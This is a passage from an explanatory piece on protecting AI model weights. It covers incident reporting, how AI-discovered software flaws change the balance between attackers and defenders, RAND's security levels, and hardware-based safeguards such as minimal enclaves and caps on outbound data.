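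Better reporting would make the absence of reported thefts more informative. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a trusted system for companies and governments to share incidents and threat intelligence as the second most important project in the field. Even if the system were confidential, it could let someone outside the affected company know whether thefts are happening.

### AI that finds software flaws

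AI models are also changing what attackers and defenders can do. In May 2025, Thiergart called it a milestone that OpenAI's o3 had recently been used to find an unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system most servers run. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its policy.

Unknown flaws are valuable to attackers because no fix exists yet, and RAND noted that defending against an attacker with two of them is very different from defending against one with fifty. In 2024 only capable states were likely to have a large stock. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, a criminal group could come closer to having a state's resources. RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, so a company's protection of its weights could then fall below SL3 even if the company weakened none of its controls.

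Defenders get the same tools, and the leading developers get the best ones first. Those developers can have a new model search their own code for flaws before anyone outside can use the model, which is an advantage as long as nobody steals it. But defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and Nevo expects attackers to adopt AI tools faster because defenders have to test each change, get approval and coordinate it across important systems. RAND described an intrusion at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

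The amount of code is also a problem. According to Nevo, a leading AI company can depend on billions of lines of code. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI-written code can spread vulnerable software faster, but it also treats better AI-written code as one of the field's main hopes.

As software flaws become easier to find, the case grows stronger for measures that still work when some of the software fails. An enclave with very little software gives attackers less to search, and a physical cap on outbound data limits how much they can steal even if they have taken over the programs inside. These measures have other weaknesses, such as faulty hardware or a dishonest custodian, but an AI model that is good at reading code does not directly make those worse.

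AI could also shorten some of these lead times, since it is good at checking and rewriting software. It is less obviously useful for constructing shielded buildings, manufacturing new chips or learning whether an employee can be trusted. A company that expects AI to speed up its security work would still have to start those tasks years ahead.
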